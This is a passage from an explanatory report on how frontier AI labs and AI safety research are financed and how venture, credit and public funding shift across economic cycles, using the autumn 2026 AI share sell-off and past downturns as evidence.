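# Financing frontier AI labs and AI safety research across economic cycles

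## Who pays for frontier AI and safety research

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training such a model uses large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, in data centres that somebody has to build and power well before the model earns anything. Most frontier labs spend more than they earn and cover the gap with outside money. Safety research, meaning work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, earns almost nothing, whether it is done at a lab, a university, a charity or a government institute.

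Both therefore depend on people who can decide to stop paying. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) describes this dependence as a chain. Finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes capability possible, and capability may or may not lead to productivity. Expectations about productivity then affect whether more finance arrives. The chain is conceptual and Herrera attaches no funding data to it, but it highlights a difficulty for the business, since investors pay now for results they expect later and can change their minds in between.

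### Money into a frontier lab

The most straightforward source of money is customers, who pay for subscriptions or for each use of a lab's model in their own products. A lab doesn't have to repay this money or give up any ownership for it. Labs often report it as annualised revenue, which usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (Xinhua, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, or roughly $4 billion a month. The figure had barely changed in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter, which implies a target somewhat above $60 billion. A lab that signs contracts based on its revenue forecasts can be unable to cover them if it misses those forecasts, even if its sales are very large.

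Share investors supply money beyond what customers pay. A share is a slice of ownership with no promise of repayment. Its holder gains only if the company pays out profits or someone buys the share for more than the holder paid. A private company sells new shares in a funding round, to investors it chooses and at a price it negotiates with them. Many buyers are venture capital funds, which pool money to buy stakes in young companies. Fund managers raise most of this money from institutions such as pension funds, university endowments and insurers. These institutions typically promise a sum at the start and hand it over in parts over several years, as the manager asks for it.

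Frontier labs now need more money than ordinary venture funds can supply. Coatue, an American investment firm, and investors from the United Arab Emirates led OpenAI's autumn 2026 round, and the company also planned to approach wealthy individuals and family offices (private firms that each manage one family's money), according to reports from other outlets relayed in HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). A company can reach far more buyers through an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public on a stock exchange. Anthropic held its IPO on 19 November 2026. OpenAI is preparing for a possible listing in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). A company receives money only from the shares it sells itself, not from later trades between investors.

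Borrowers promise lenders fixed payments on fixed dates, and lenders, unlike shareholders, get no more than that however well the business does. If the borrower fails, lenders have a claim on what is left ahead of shareholders. Debt can come from banks, bonds (loans divided into pieces that investors can trade) or private credit (loans from investment funds). Other companies owe some of the debt that finances a lab's work. CoreWeave, for example, borrows to buy AI chips and rents out access to them. A lab that rents computing power from such a company depends partly on that company's ability to borrow and repay, even if the lab itself has never borrowed.

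Suppliers also finance frontier labs. Chipmakers and hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, have bought shares in labs that are also their customers. A supplier can also lend to its customer, guarantee the customer's debts or accept shares in place of cash. The lab then spends part of the money on orders from the supplier. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, count this circular financing among the weak points of the AI boom. The lab gets real computing power from the arrangement, but its supplier, its investor and perhaps its guarantor may all be one company, so a bad year for that company can threaten the lab's computing supply and its funding at the same time.

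Labs inside large companies get their money from the parent company's other businesses. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose advertising and cloud businesses make large profits, and Meta pays for its own models out of advertising. These labs don't have to raise money from outside investors, but they compete with every other use of the parent's profits and can lose funding in a single budget meeting.

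A single total for "AI funding" would be misleading because the available figures measure different things. Wang and Chen cite $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, and a Goldman Sachs model in which AI-related capital expenditure (spending on long-lived things such as chips and buildings) reaches about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion by 2031. Much of that capital expenditure never passes through a lab's accounts. The cash is also very unevenly spread. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, took in $75.2 billion from its data-centre business in one quarter, 1.5 times OpenAI's annualised revenue. Wang and Chen argue for judging each layer of the industry separately because chipmakers already collect the money, while model developers' valuations depend much more on future profits. They wrote in May 2026, before AI shares fell in the autumn, but the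 distinction doesn't depend on share prices.

### Valuations, commitments and cash

A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. In a funding round, the investors agree on a pre-money valuation, which is the company's valuation before their cash goes in. Adding the cash gives the post-money valuation.

OpenAI's round shows that a company's valuation can be a poor guide to how much cash it has raised. HedgeCo.Net reports a post-money valuation of $1.25 trillion and a target of up to $20 billion in new money. If OpenAI raised the full $20 billion, the pre-money valuation would be $1.23 trillion and the new investors would own 1.6% of the company. By early November it had reportedly secured about $11 billion. If it had stopped there, at the same share price, the post-money valuation would have been $1.241 trillion, less than 1% below the headline figure,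 but the company would have had 45% less new cash to spend.

Investors who value a company at 25 times its yearly sales usually justify the price by estimating its future cash. In the standard method, which Wang and Chen set out, an analyst forecasts the cash left over in each future year after the company has paid its costs and bought its equipment, then divides the amount for year *t* by (1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *r* is the yearly return investors require. The value today is the sum of the results, plus an allowance for the years beyond the forecast. The choice of *r* matters more for cash that is further off. A payment of $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 now to an investor who requires 5% a year, and about $46 to one who requires 8%. A rise in *r* can therefore remove a good part of the valuation of a lab whose profits lie mostly in the 2030s, even if its products, customers and forecasts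 don't change.

A fall in share price doesn't reduce a company's cash. Anthropic's shares fell 9.1% the day after its IPO (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*), but the company still had all the money it had raised. The lower price hurts the company later, when it has to give up a larger stake to raise the same amount. Employees paid partly in shares feel the loss sooner.

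Money that investors commit to a lab may not arrive. OpenAI first sought about $30 billion but cut its target by $10 billion after some investors reduced the amounts they had said they would invest (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). On 2 December it was still struggling to close the smaller round (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*). Investors may have room to pull back until a round closes and the money arrives, and even a signed agreement can spread payments over years or attach conditions to them. Labs also make commitments of their own, above all compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity over several years. This creates a mismatch when a lab is bound to make those payments but its investors can still back out.

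### Money into safety research

Safety research costs far less than training frontier models. Most of the money goes to salaries and some to computing time, which matters more as researchers run larger experiments. The funding reaches researchers by three routes.

Labs pay for some safety research from their own budgets. That money comes from the same customer revenue, investment and loans that fund the rest of the lab, and safety staff compete with product teams for chips. Labs also support some outside researchers with grants, contracts or free use of their models. A lab may have good commercial reasons to pay for this work, since a model that behaves badly loses customers and attracts lawsuits, but very little of the work produces sales that a finance department could attribute to it.

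Philanthropy pays for much of the safety research done outside the labs. The donors are wealthy individuals and foundations, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and they do not seek a financial return. Their giving still depends on the markets, because a donor whose fortune consists of technology shares has less to give when those shares fall. A charity funded by such a donor may therefore lose income in a slump at the same time as the labs, even though it is formally independent of the AI industry.

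Governments pay through research grants, university funding and their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Public budgets depend on political calendars and tax receipts, so they don't necessarily fall when AI share prices do. Government funding is also slow, so a research group that loses a donor in March can seldom replace the money with a government grant by June.

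### Three cycles that can part company

People in finance talk about "the cycle" as though there were only one. At least three affect this money.

The business cycle is the rise and fall of output and employment in the whole economy. The credit cycle is the loosening and tightening of lending terms, including the interest rate, the security lenders ask for and whether a risky borrower can get a loan. The sector cycle is the rise and fall of investment and prices in one industry, which here means AI.

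The three moved separately in late 2026. US output, adjusted for inflation, grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is growth of about 1.1% in the quarter itself. That autumn, a fall in AI shares pulled the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, more than 10% below its October peak.

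The third quarter ended in September and the index peaked on 6 October, so strong summer growth can't prove that the economy held up during the sell-off. Later figures are weaker but don't amount to a recession. Chinn (2026) noted in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* that estimates made during the fourth quarter put growth for that quarter at 2.9%. In November, employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added. Unemployment slipped to 4%, which an ING economist quoted by Xinhua attributed more to people leaving the workforce than to people finding jobs.

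Credit was tightening for reasons that had little to do with AI. Consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure. By early December, traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that month at about 95%. The US government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years, and nearly every other American borrower pays more than the government does. AI companies also faced pressure specific to their industry. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported in early November that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had reached a record high.

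A strong economy can hurt a lab if it leads to higher interest rates, which raise both *r* in the valuation sum and the cost of loans. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, observed that the growth figure could give the Federal Reserve more room to raise rates. On 4 December, by contrast, the poor jobs report slightly lowered government borrowing costs, but AI shares still fell because of Nvidia's troubles and the news of OpenAI's missed target. The S&P 500 lost about 1.5% even though more of its companies rose than fell, as the Associated Press reported in *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). AI companies now make up so much of the index that it is a poor gauge of business in general.

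The three cycles affect one another. Brown attributes part of the upward revision to third-quarter growth to business investment fuelled by the AI build-out, so a sharp cut in data-centre spending would eventually lower measured growth too. Growth would fall by less than the cut, because many of the chips come from abroad and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate output. A lab or research group is in most danger if all three cycles turn down at once, with customers spending less, lenders pulling back and investors losing interest in AI within the same few months.

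### Five questions, in order

Anyone deciding whether to fund a lab or a research group, or judging whether one could survive a slump, has to answer five questions in order, because each answer limits the possible answers to the next.

1. Which cycle is turning? A fall in AI shares during an otherwise healthy economy threatens different payers from a general recession.
2. Who stops paying? Customers, share investors, lenders, suppliers, parent companies and donors react to different things and at different speeds.
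3. What does the organisation already owe? Rent, debt payments and compute commitments fall due whether or not new money comes in.
4. What gets cut? After the binding payments, managers choose among the rest, and safety research is usually somewhere in the rest.
5. Who can replace the money, and how soon? A willing new funder is of little use to a group whose cash runs out before the grant arrives.

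## Telling whether investors' appetite for risk is rising or falling

A lab's valuation can fall because its prospects have worsened or because investors have begun to require a higher return. The cause affects how the lab can respond, because it can improve a weak product but can only wait out or plan around a general fall in investors' appetite for risk.

### How a higher required return shrinks a valuation

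For a single payment *C* due in *t* years, the standard discounting method gives a value today of

*PV* = *C* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

The required return, *r*, is what investors could earn on a safe loan to the government plus a risk premium, the extra expected return they demand for holding something risky. When people in finance say that appetite for risk has fallen, they mean that this premium has risen.

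Suppose investors expect $100 from a lab in ten years. If they require a 12% annual return, they will pay $32.20 for it now. If they require 18%, they will pay $19.11, about 41% less. For $100 due in two years, the same change lowers the price only from $79.72 to $71.82, or about 10%. A payment due in t years keeps (1.12/1.18)ᵗ of its value, so each extra year removes about 5% of what is left, and a payment a little over thirteen years away loses half its value.

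If investors expect a lab to pay them $10 billion in two years and $100 billion in ten, the lab is worth about $40.2 billion at a 12% discount rate and $26.3 billion at 18%, a fall of 35%. To regain its old valuation at the higher rate, it would have to convince investors that the ten-year payment will be about $173 billion. A chipmaker that collects most of its cash in the next few years would lose much less from the same change.

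An observer can't tell from the price alone whether investors want a higher return or expect less money. The $100 payment also falls to about $19 if investors still require 12% but cut their forecast to $59. Economists call a version of this the joint-test problem: anyone who says a price is wrong is also relying on their own estimate of the return investors should require. Wang and Chen apply it to AI shares. An observer therefore also needs evidence about forecasts, interest rates and lending.

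### What makes investors ask for more

Interest rates are the simplest cause. When the government pays more to borrow, *r* rises and the lab's valuation falls, even if investors' appetite for risk hasn't changed. One rough check is to look at government borrowing costs on the day AI shares fell. If they rose, interest rates may be the cause. They fell slightly on 4 December 2026, so interest rates probably didn't cause that day's fall in AI shares.

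Losses can also make investors more cautious, and the caution seems to spread to people who haven't lost anything. *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) measures this using two surveys of a large Italian bank's clients. The bank surveyed 1,686 of them in the summer of 2007. In June 2009, after the financial crisis, the researchers had the same survey company call back those who were still clients, and 666 agreed to answer again.

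The interviewers offered each client an imaginary gamble, with an even chance of €10,000 or nothing, and asked what certain sum the client would take instead. The gamble is worth €5,000 on average, so a client who would settle for €4,000 is giving up €1,000 to avoid the risk. The average client was willing to give up €973 in 2007 and €2,215 in 2009. In a separate question about their investments, the share who wanted no risk at all rose from 16% to 43%. The gamble is the better measure of appetite for risk because its odds never changed, so clients who had only become more pessimistic about the stock market had no reason to answer it differently.

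Lost wealth does not seem to explain why the clients became more cautious. Among the 295 who had made no financial losses during the crash, the sum they would give up to avoid a gamble rose from €649 to €2,260, about as much as for everyone else. Caution also rose at least as much among government employees and retired people on state-backed pensions, whose incomes were fairly safe. Guiso and colleagues suspected that fear was the cause, and tested this by showing students a five-minute torture scene from the film *Hostel*. Those students would give up $672 more to avoid a gamble than students who hadn't watched it, although the effect came entirely from students who dislike horror films.

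The survey is good evidence that household investors can become more cautious all at once, but weaker evidence about the people who finance frontier labs. Guiso and colleagues cite an experiment in which financial professionals also took fewer risks after reading about a crash, but they also cite a survey of English brokerage customers that found no change in attitudes to risk between September 2008 and March 2009. They attribute the difference to the English survey having started when the crisis was already under way. Stated caution was also only modestly linked to actual sales. After the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, clients whose stated caution had risen sold an average of 5.2% of their assets a month, against 2.1% for the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

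I would also discount one of the paper's calculations.

They estimate that doubling risk aversion for one year would roughly halve share prices, which is enough to explain the crash. But under the formula above, if the required return rises from 12% to 19% for one year and next year's price is unchanged, today's price falls by only about 6%. Prices come close to halving only if investors expect the higher required return to last for many years.

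Lenders can become more cautious too, and their caution is easier to measure. A credit spread is the difference between the interest rate a company pays to borrow and the rate the government pays. In *Credit Spreads and Business Cycle Fluctuations*, Gilchrist and Zakrajšek (2012) built an index of these spreads from data on individual companies. They split the index into a part that reflects expected defaults and a remainder, which they call the excess bond premium.

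Suppose a data-centre company borrows at an interest rate five percentage points above the government's, and lenders expect defaults to cost them three points a year. The other two points are their reward for bearing the risk. If that five-point spread widens to seven while expected losses stay at three, lenders have become more cautious. But if expected losses have risen to five, the reward is still two points, so the company has become a worse borrower and the lenders' attitude to risk may not have changed.

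Gilchrist and Zakrajšek found that economic activity and asset prices fell after the excess bond premium jumped for reasons unrelated to the current state of the economy. They think banks and other financial firms had become less able to bear risk and so supplied less credit. Gilchrist's related forecasting work, *The Role of Financial Factors in Economic Fluctuations*, reports that credit spreads accounted for all of the improvement in accuracy at horizons of up to a year. The method should work less well for AI borrowers alone, because they are young companies with little history from which to estimate defaults.

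The last cause is mechanical, because pension funds and endowments usually try to keep a fixed percentage of their money in each kind of investment. Take an endowment with $8 billion in listed shares and $2 billion in private funds, which puts it exactly at its 20% limit for private holdings. If the shares fall by a quarter, the total drops to $8 billion and the private holdings make up 25% of it. The endowment is now $400 million over its limit without having bought anything. It can't easily sell its stakes in private funds, so it promises less money to new ones.

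Robinson, of the Fuqua School of Business, found that private funds both ask investors for more money and pay more back when share valuations are high, but that the payments back vary more. When valuations are low, investors therefore tend to put in more cash than they receive, which makes the squeeze worse. The swing in net payments is larger for venture funds than for funds that buy established companies.

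This pressure can take years to reach startups. *Short-Term America Revisited* (Gompers and Lerner, 2003) points out that many investors wanted to cut back on venture capital after the 1987 crash, yet the flow of money into venture funds kept rising until the last quarter of 1989. Investors had already promised the money, which each fund collects in stages. A frontier lab may get less warning, since its largest investors decide round by round whether to invest.

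### Overreaction or real news

There is evidence that venture investors respond both to news about technology and to the supply of money. A fall in funding may therefore reflect their judgment of the companies, or it may reflect a shortage of money, in which case good companies lose funding along with bad ones.

In *Money chasing deals*, Gompers and Lerner (2000) tested whether money flowing into venture funds raises the prices those funds pay for startups. A promising technology would both attract money and raise prices, so they controlled for the companies' characteristics and for share prices on the public market. They also used money flowing into buyout funds, which buy established companies, as a stand-in for the general supply of investment money, because a rush of money into buyouts is not a sign that startups have improved.

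The effect remained after these checks. It was strongest in the American states with the most venture investment, and the changes in valuation appeared unrelated to whether the companies eventually succeeded. Investors with more money were competing for a limited number of attractive deals. A lab that raised money at a high price in such a period should be careful about treating that price as a measure of its merits.

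*Venture capital investment cycles* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2008), which covers investments from 1975 to 1998, gives a more favourable picture. According to the review in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021), it found that the venture capitalists with the most experience in an industry invested more in it when public markets signalled that it was promising, and their results didn't suffer. This suggests that not everyone who invests in a boom is simply following the crowd.

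But plenty of investors have gone too far. Gompers and Lerner describe the disk-drive boom of the early 1980s, when venture funds backed nineteen manufacturers. Industry sales did grow, from $27 million in 1978 to $1.3 billion in 1983, but the funds had overestimated how many companies could make money from disk drives. The average listed disk-drive company lost 68% of its value between October 1983 and December 1984, and venture capitalists became very reluctant to fund computer hardware.

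The same chapter gives a rough estimate of the waste. Across twenty manufacturing industries between 1965 and 1992, a dollar of venture capital produced about 15% less patenting in the most heavily funded 1% of industry-years than in the rest. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, and the data stop before the internet boom. Still, the figure suggests that venture capital produces less innovation per dollar in a boom, but still produces some.

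A crash doesn't prove that investors were foolish beforehand. Janeway and colleagues describe a model by economists Pástor and Veronesi in which prices rise and then collapse even though all investors are rational. While a technology is small, its failure would hurt only a few investments, and investors can protect themselves by holding many others. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can't diversify away the risk, so they demand a higher premium for bearing it, and prices fall even though the technology works. AI companies now make up a large part of the American stock market, so the argument partly applies to them.

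A lab trying to raise money benefits from knowing which investors are leaving. If investors with long experience of AI are cutting back, the lab should re-examine its forecasts. If newcomers and overstretched institutions are leaving while the specialists stay, a shortage of money is the more likely explanation. Even accurate long-run forecasts may not protect a lab, though. Wang and Chen cite evidence that a sharp rise in an industry's shares makes a crash more likely without lowering average returns. An investor can accept that average, but it doesn't help a lab that runs out of cash in the crash year.

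### Five indicators and what they miss

None of the following indicators isolates the risk premium. They are most useful when an analyst reads them together and compares them with changes in sales forecasts and government borrowing costs.

- Listed AI share prices change every trading day, which makes them the fastest indicator. They also mix together sales news, interest rates, appetite for risk and the troubles of individual companies. It helps to compare a fall in price with any change in expected profits, and to look at a dozen companies instead of one.
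- Credit spreads show what lenders think, and lenders have less reason than shareholders to care about distant hopes. A wider spread may still mean only that one borrower has become riskier. Few labs have bonds that trade, so analysts usually have to watch the companies that build and rent out data centres. A narrow spread is also little comfort if government rates have risen, because the borrower pays both.
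- IPO activity shows whether public investors will buy new shares in risky companies. It is a poor warning of a peak, because experienced venture capitalists are good at listing companies when prices are highest, as Janeway and colleagues note. A busy period may therefore come just before a fall. A single large listing reveals little about whether smaller companies could follow, and a quiet period may only mean that few companies were ready.
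- The size of a funding round against its target is the most direct evidence about private money. The original target is the one to use. When OpenAI cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion, the $11 billion it had reportedly secured went from 37% of the goal to 55% without another dollar arriving. Targets also reach the press through leaks, and companies have reasons to choose flattering ones.
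- Time between rounds tends to lengthen when investors hesitate. It also lengthens when a company earns enough to do without them, and a short gap may mean either eager investors or a lab that is burning through its cash. This indicator is slow, since nobody knows how long a gap is until it ends, and there are too few frontier labs for an average to mean much.

If share prices fall and spreads widen while forecasts hold up, that is a reasonable sign that appetite for risk has weakened. Smaller funding rounds at several unrelated companies would make the case much stronger. Venture funds' reported valuations of their own holdings are not a useful sign, because the funds often leave them unchanged until a company sells new shares or goes public.

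### Reading the autumn of 2026

AI shares fell much further than the S&P 500, which dropped just over 10% from its peak on 6 October. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figures for individual companies for roughly the first three weeks of November.

| Company | Main AI business | Share price change to 20 November |
|---|---|---|
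| Nebius and Iren | Renting out computing power | Down more than 35% each |
| Sandisk | Memory and storage | Down 34% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | Down more than 29% |
| Dell and Vertiv | Servers; power and cooling equipment | Down more than 20% each |
| Western Digital | Storage | Down 19% |
| CoreWeave | Renting out computing power | Down 18% |
| Broadcom | AI and networking chips | Up 6% |

Nvidia alone lost about $1.4 trillion of market value.

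Investors were already worried about spending before the resignation. Tangermann (2026), in *Investors Are Getting Palpably Nervous About the AI Industry's Financial Situation*, reported on 2 November that Alphabet had just lost well over half a trillion dollars in market value, the largest loss in its history. CoreWeave's shares had been falling for months. Much of the concern was about circular financing between AI companies and their customers.

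Nvidia's shares fell on 12 November, the day it announced the resignation of its CEO, Jensen Huang (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia shares sell off as CEO Jensen Huang resigns*). Over the five trading days to 13 November they lost 12.75%, while the S&P 500 gained 2.5% and the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, gained 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026). Both indexes were unlikely to rise if investors were avoiding risk in general, so most of Nvidia's loss that week probably came from its own troubles. Besides the resignation, these included an investigation the board had announced on 8 November, after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang.

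That week accounts for only part of the fall in the share price. A 12.75% loss alone would have left a shareholder with about $87 of every $100 held at the end of October, but by 20 November only about $71 remained. The shares therefore lost roughly another 19% on the other trading days. Some of that may be a delayed reaction to Huang's exit, so these figures don't show exactly how much each cause contributed.

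Nvidia's sales do not explain the fall. Revenue in the quarter to 25 October was $115.8 billion, up 103% in a year, and the company forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter. Those figures mostly reflect decisions that customers had already made, so investors could accept them and still doubt that spending would continue at this rate into 2028. Investors could also have begun to demand a higher return. Broadcom's rise counts against the idea that they were abandoning every AI supplier, although some investors may have expected Broadcom to win business from a weakened Nvidia.

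The two worries also overlap. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported doubts about whether Nvidia could keep up its partnerships and its financing of other AI companies without Huang. If Nvidia stops supporting its customers, some of them will buy fewer chips, so Huang's departure could reduce spending across the industry.

The other indicators mostly point to a weaker appetite for AI risk. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record in early November, and OpenAI struggled to fill even its smaller round. Anthropic completed its IPO, so public investors were still buying, but its shares fell the next day. It is too early to learn anything from the time between rounds. The prospect of higher interest rates probably further reduced investors' appetite for risk.

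By early December, OpenAI's missed revenue target had also given investors a reason to lower their forecasts for labs and their suppliers. That news can't explain the falls in October and most of November unless some investors had expected it. Nvidia's next results should help show whether investors are responding to weaker demand or requiring a higher return. If revenue is near $130 billion, customers keep their spending plans and the shares still fall, a higher required return is the likelier cause. If customers start to cancel orders, the cause is weaker demand.

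## Using past downturns to estimate a fall in funding

A lab or research group planning its budget needs some idea of how far funding could fall and how long it would take to recover. Past downturns give a range, but only if the people who stopped paying resemble the organisation's own funders and stopped for a similar reason.

### Three falls in American venture funding

The largest fall followed the internet boom. American startups raised roughly $105 billion in 2000 and about $20 billion in 2003, according to the MoneyTree survey by the accounting firm PwC and the National Venture Capital Association. Yearly funding didn't pass its 2000 level again until about 2018, even without adjusting for inflation. Funding fell much less in the 2008 financial crisis. It dropped by about a third between 2007 and 2009 and took four to seven years from the peak to recover, depending on the database.

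KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) gives more detailed figures for the downturn that began in 2021, using quarterly totals from PitchBook, a company that tracks private deals. US venture funding peaked at $100.6 billion in the last quarter of 2021 and fell to a low of $36.3 billion in the third quarter of 2023. Funding passed the old peak in the spring of 2025, dropped below it for the rest of that year, then jumped to $267.2 billion in early 2026.

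| Start of fall | Type of funding | Fall | Time to the low | Time from peak to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | All US venture funding, by year | About 80% | 3 years | About 18 years |
| 2007 | All US venture funding, by year | About a third | 2 years | 4 to 7 years |
| 2021 | All US venture funding, by year | 53% | 2 years | 5 years |
| 2021 | All US venture funding, by quarter | 64% | 1¾ years | 3½ years, briefly |
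| 2021 | Rounds valuing a company at $1 billion or more, worldwide, by quarter | 80% | 2½ years | 3¾ years |
| 2022 | First-ever rounds of US startups, by year | 36% | 2 years | 3 years |

Quarterly figures make a fall look deeper because they compare the best quarter with the worst. The 53% fall in yearly funding is therefore the fair figure to compare with the earlier downturns.

After 2021, highly valued companies lost much more funding than startups raising money for the first time. The 80% figure somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a company whose valuation falls below $1 billion is no longer counted, even if it still raises money. It is still the closest match in the table to a frontier lab's position. The United States had no official recession in 2022 or 2023, so a strong economy is little protection against this kind of fall.

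### What recessions do to startups

Recessions seem to hit young companies hardest. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) compared venture deals in months inside and outside official US recessions from 1976 to 2019. The number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% in recessions, and the money invested in them fell by 39%. No single recession accounted for the result.

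An established lab may not be safe in a recession, even though the number of late-stage deals barely changed. The estimated fall in the amount invested in those deals was large, like the early-stage fall, but too imprecise to rule out chance, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the two falls statistically. Their data end before private companies began raising tens of billions of dollars at a time.

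Early-stage deals fell because investors avoided companies they had not backed before. The share of follow-on deals, in which the lead investor had already put money into the company, rose by 3.4 percentage points, or about 15% above its usual level. A new startup may therefore struggle to find its first backer even when venture funds still have cash, because the funds are saving it for companies they have already backed.

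Trouble in one industry can also spread to another through a shared investor. Howell and colleagues cite the economist Richard Townsend's finding that, in the years after the internet crash, venture funds with heavy investments in information technology were more likely to stop funding their other companies, such as biotechnology firms. A startup outside AI could lose its funding in the same way if its main investor had invested mostly in AI.

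To see what happened to research, Howell and colleagues linked the deals to 2.68 million American patents and counted how often later patents cited each one. In normal times, a patent from a venture-backed company was about 2.5 times as likely as other patents to be among the most-cited 1% of patents from the same month. In recessions it was only about twice as likely, and early-stage companies accounted for the whole decline.

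Companies that filed patents in both booms and downturns did not become less inventive during downturns, so Howell and colleagues think investors had shifted to less adventurous startups. In a later version, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation* (2020), they traced the effect to early-stage investment in startup hubs, where investors moved towards companies closer to making a profit.

Startups that had raised money in the six months before a recession did not show the decline in patent quality. Howell and colleagues take this as evidence that a shortage of money was a cause of the decline, since these startups had more cash left. But startups that raise money at the top of a boom may have been different to begin with.

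*Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) found that startups first funded in busy markets were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public had higher valuations and more patents. If investors back riskier startups in a boom, some of the apparent benefit of raising money early may come from the kind of company they chose.

*Financing Risk and Innovation* (2017), a later paper by the same pair, gives a theoretical reason for investors to become less bold. It models financing risk, the danger that a startup makes good progress but can't find anyone to pay for its next stage. The following example is simplified and ignores interest.

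Suppose a startup needs $10 million now and another $10 million in a year. It has a 20% chance of success, in which case it will be worth $120 million. An investor who waits for the first year's results before making the second payment can expect to gain

−10 + 0.2 × (120 − 10) = $12 million.

If there is only a 50% chance that the investor will have money for the second payment, the expected gain falls to $1 million. The investor could avoid this risk by paying all $20 million at the start, but the expected gain would then be only $4 million, because four times out of five the idea would fail and the second $10 million would be wasted.

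Suppose a more cautious startup has an 80% chance of being worth $37.5 million. Paying in two stages again gives an expected gain of $12 million, while paying everything at once gives $10 million. Protecting this startup from a future shortage of money therefore costs the investor only $2 million in expected gain, whereas protecting the adventurous one uses up most of the expected gain. Investors who fear a shortage may therefore turn down the adventurous startup even when they have enough cash to fund it.

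### Why some companies do more research in a recession

Some companies have good reason to do more research when business is poor. Suppose an engineer can either bring in $400,000 of sales or spend the year on research that will eventually be worth $300,000. The company should put the engineer on sales. If a recession cuts those sales to $150,000, research becomes the better use of the engineer's time.

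But the company still has to pay the engineer's salary. A company with savings can do that, but one short of cash may have to abandon the research even though it is now the better choice. Research is also hard to borrow against, because most of the money goes on salaries and a lender can't seize and resell half-finished knowledge.

*Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion and colleagues, 2012) covers about 13,000 French firms over roughly a decade to 2004. Firms that could borrow freely put a larger share of their investment into research in bad times. At firms with tighter credit, that share tended to fall in bad times and didn't rise by as much when business improved. The effect appeared mainly in industries that relied heavily on outside finance or had few physical assets to offer as security.

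Research spending can also depend on money from shareholders. *Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) studied listed American high-technology companies during the boom of the 1990s. It found that research spending at young companies depended on the cash they earned and the new shares they sold, but it found no significant link at mature companies. It estimated that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the boom in research spending, so a loss of finance could reverse much of it.

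A lab inside a profitable parent company resembles the mature firms, as long as the parent's managers still want the research. An independent frontier lab, despite its size, resembles the young firms because it pays for research partly by selling shares.

### When governments stopped paying for AI research

Governments made the best-known cuts to AI research. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and judged that it had fallen far short of its promises. The council then withdrew support from AI research at most British universities. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also cut its AI grants in the mid-1970s, after Congress pressed the military to fund only research with a direct military use.

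Companies and private investors were much more involved in the second round of cuts, in the late 1980s. Many companies had bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and some ran them on costly computers built for the AI programming language Lisp. Cheaper general-purpose machines replaced the Lisp computers, expert-system companies failed, and governments reduced their funding. Symbolics, which made Lisp computers, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1993. Its assets sold for about $535,000 two years later, and its shareholders received nothing.

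That account of the late 1980s comes largely from Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies. It reports that attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, a 74% drop. Attendance is only a rough guide to funding, and the research money was part of larger defence and science budgets, so neither round of cuts gives a reliable percentage for planning.

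The study counts the late 1980s as the only true winter in AI's history. But a database of companies is poor evidence about the 1970s winter, when there were few AI companies and governments paid for most research. For a government institute or university group, the 1970s may be the better comparison. The main danger then was that officials would lose faith in the whole field, which could happen even while private investment was growing.

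### Does money leave AI or move within it?

The same study argues that since the late 1980s money has mostly moved from one AI theme to another rather than leaving AI. Total private investment in AI fell by 28%, from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, as interest rates rose and technology shares fell. It then rose to $344.7 billion in 2025.

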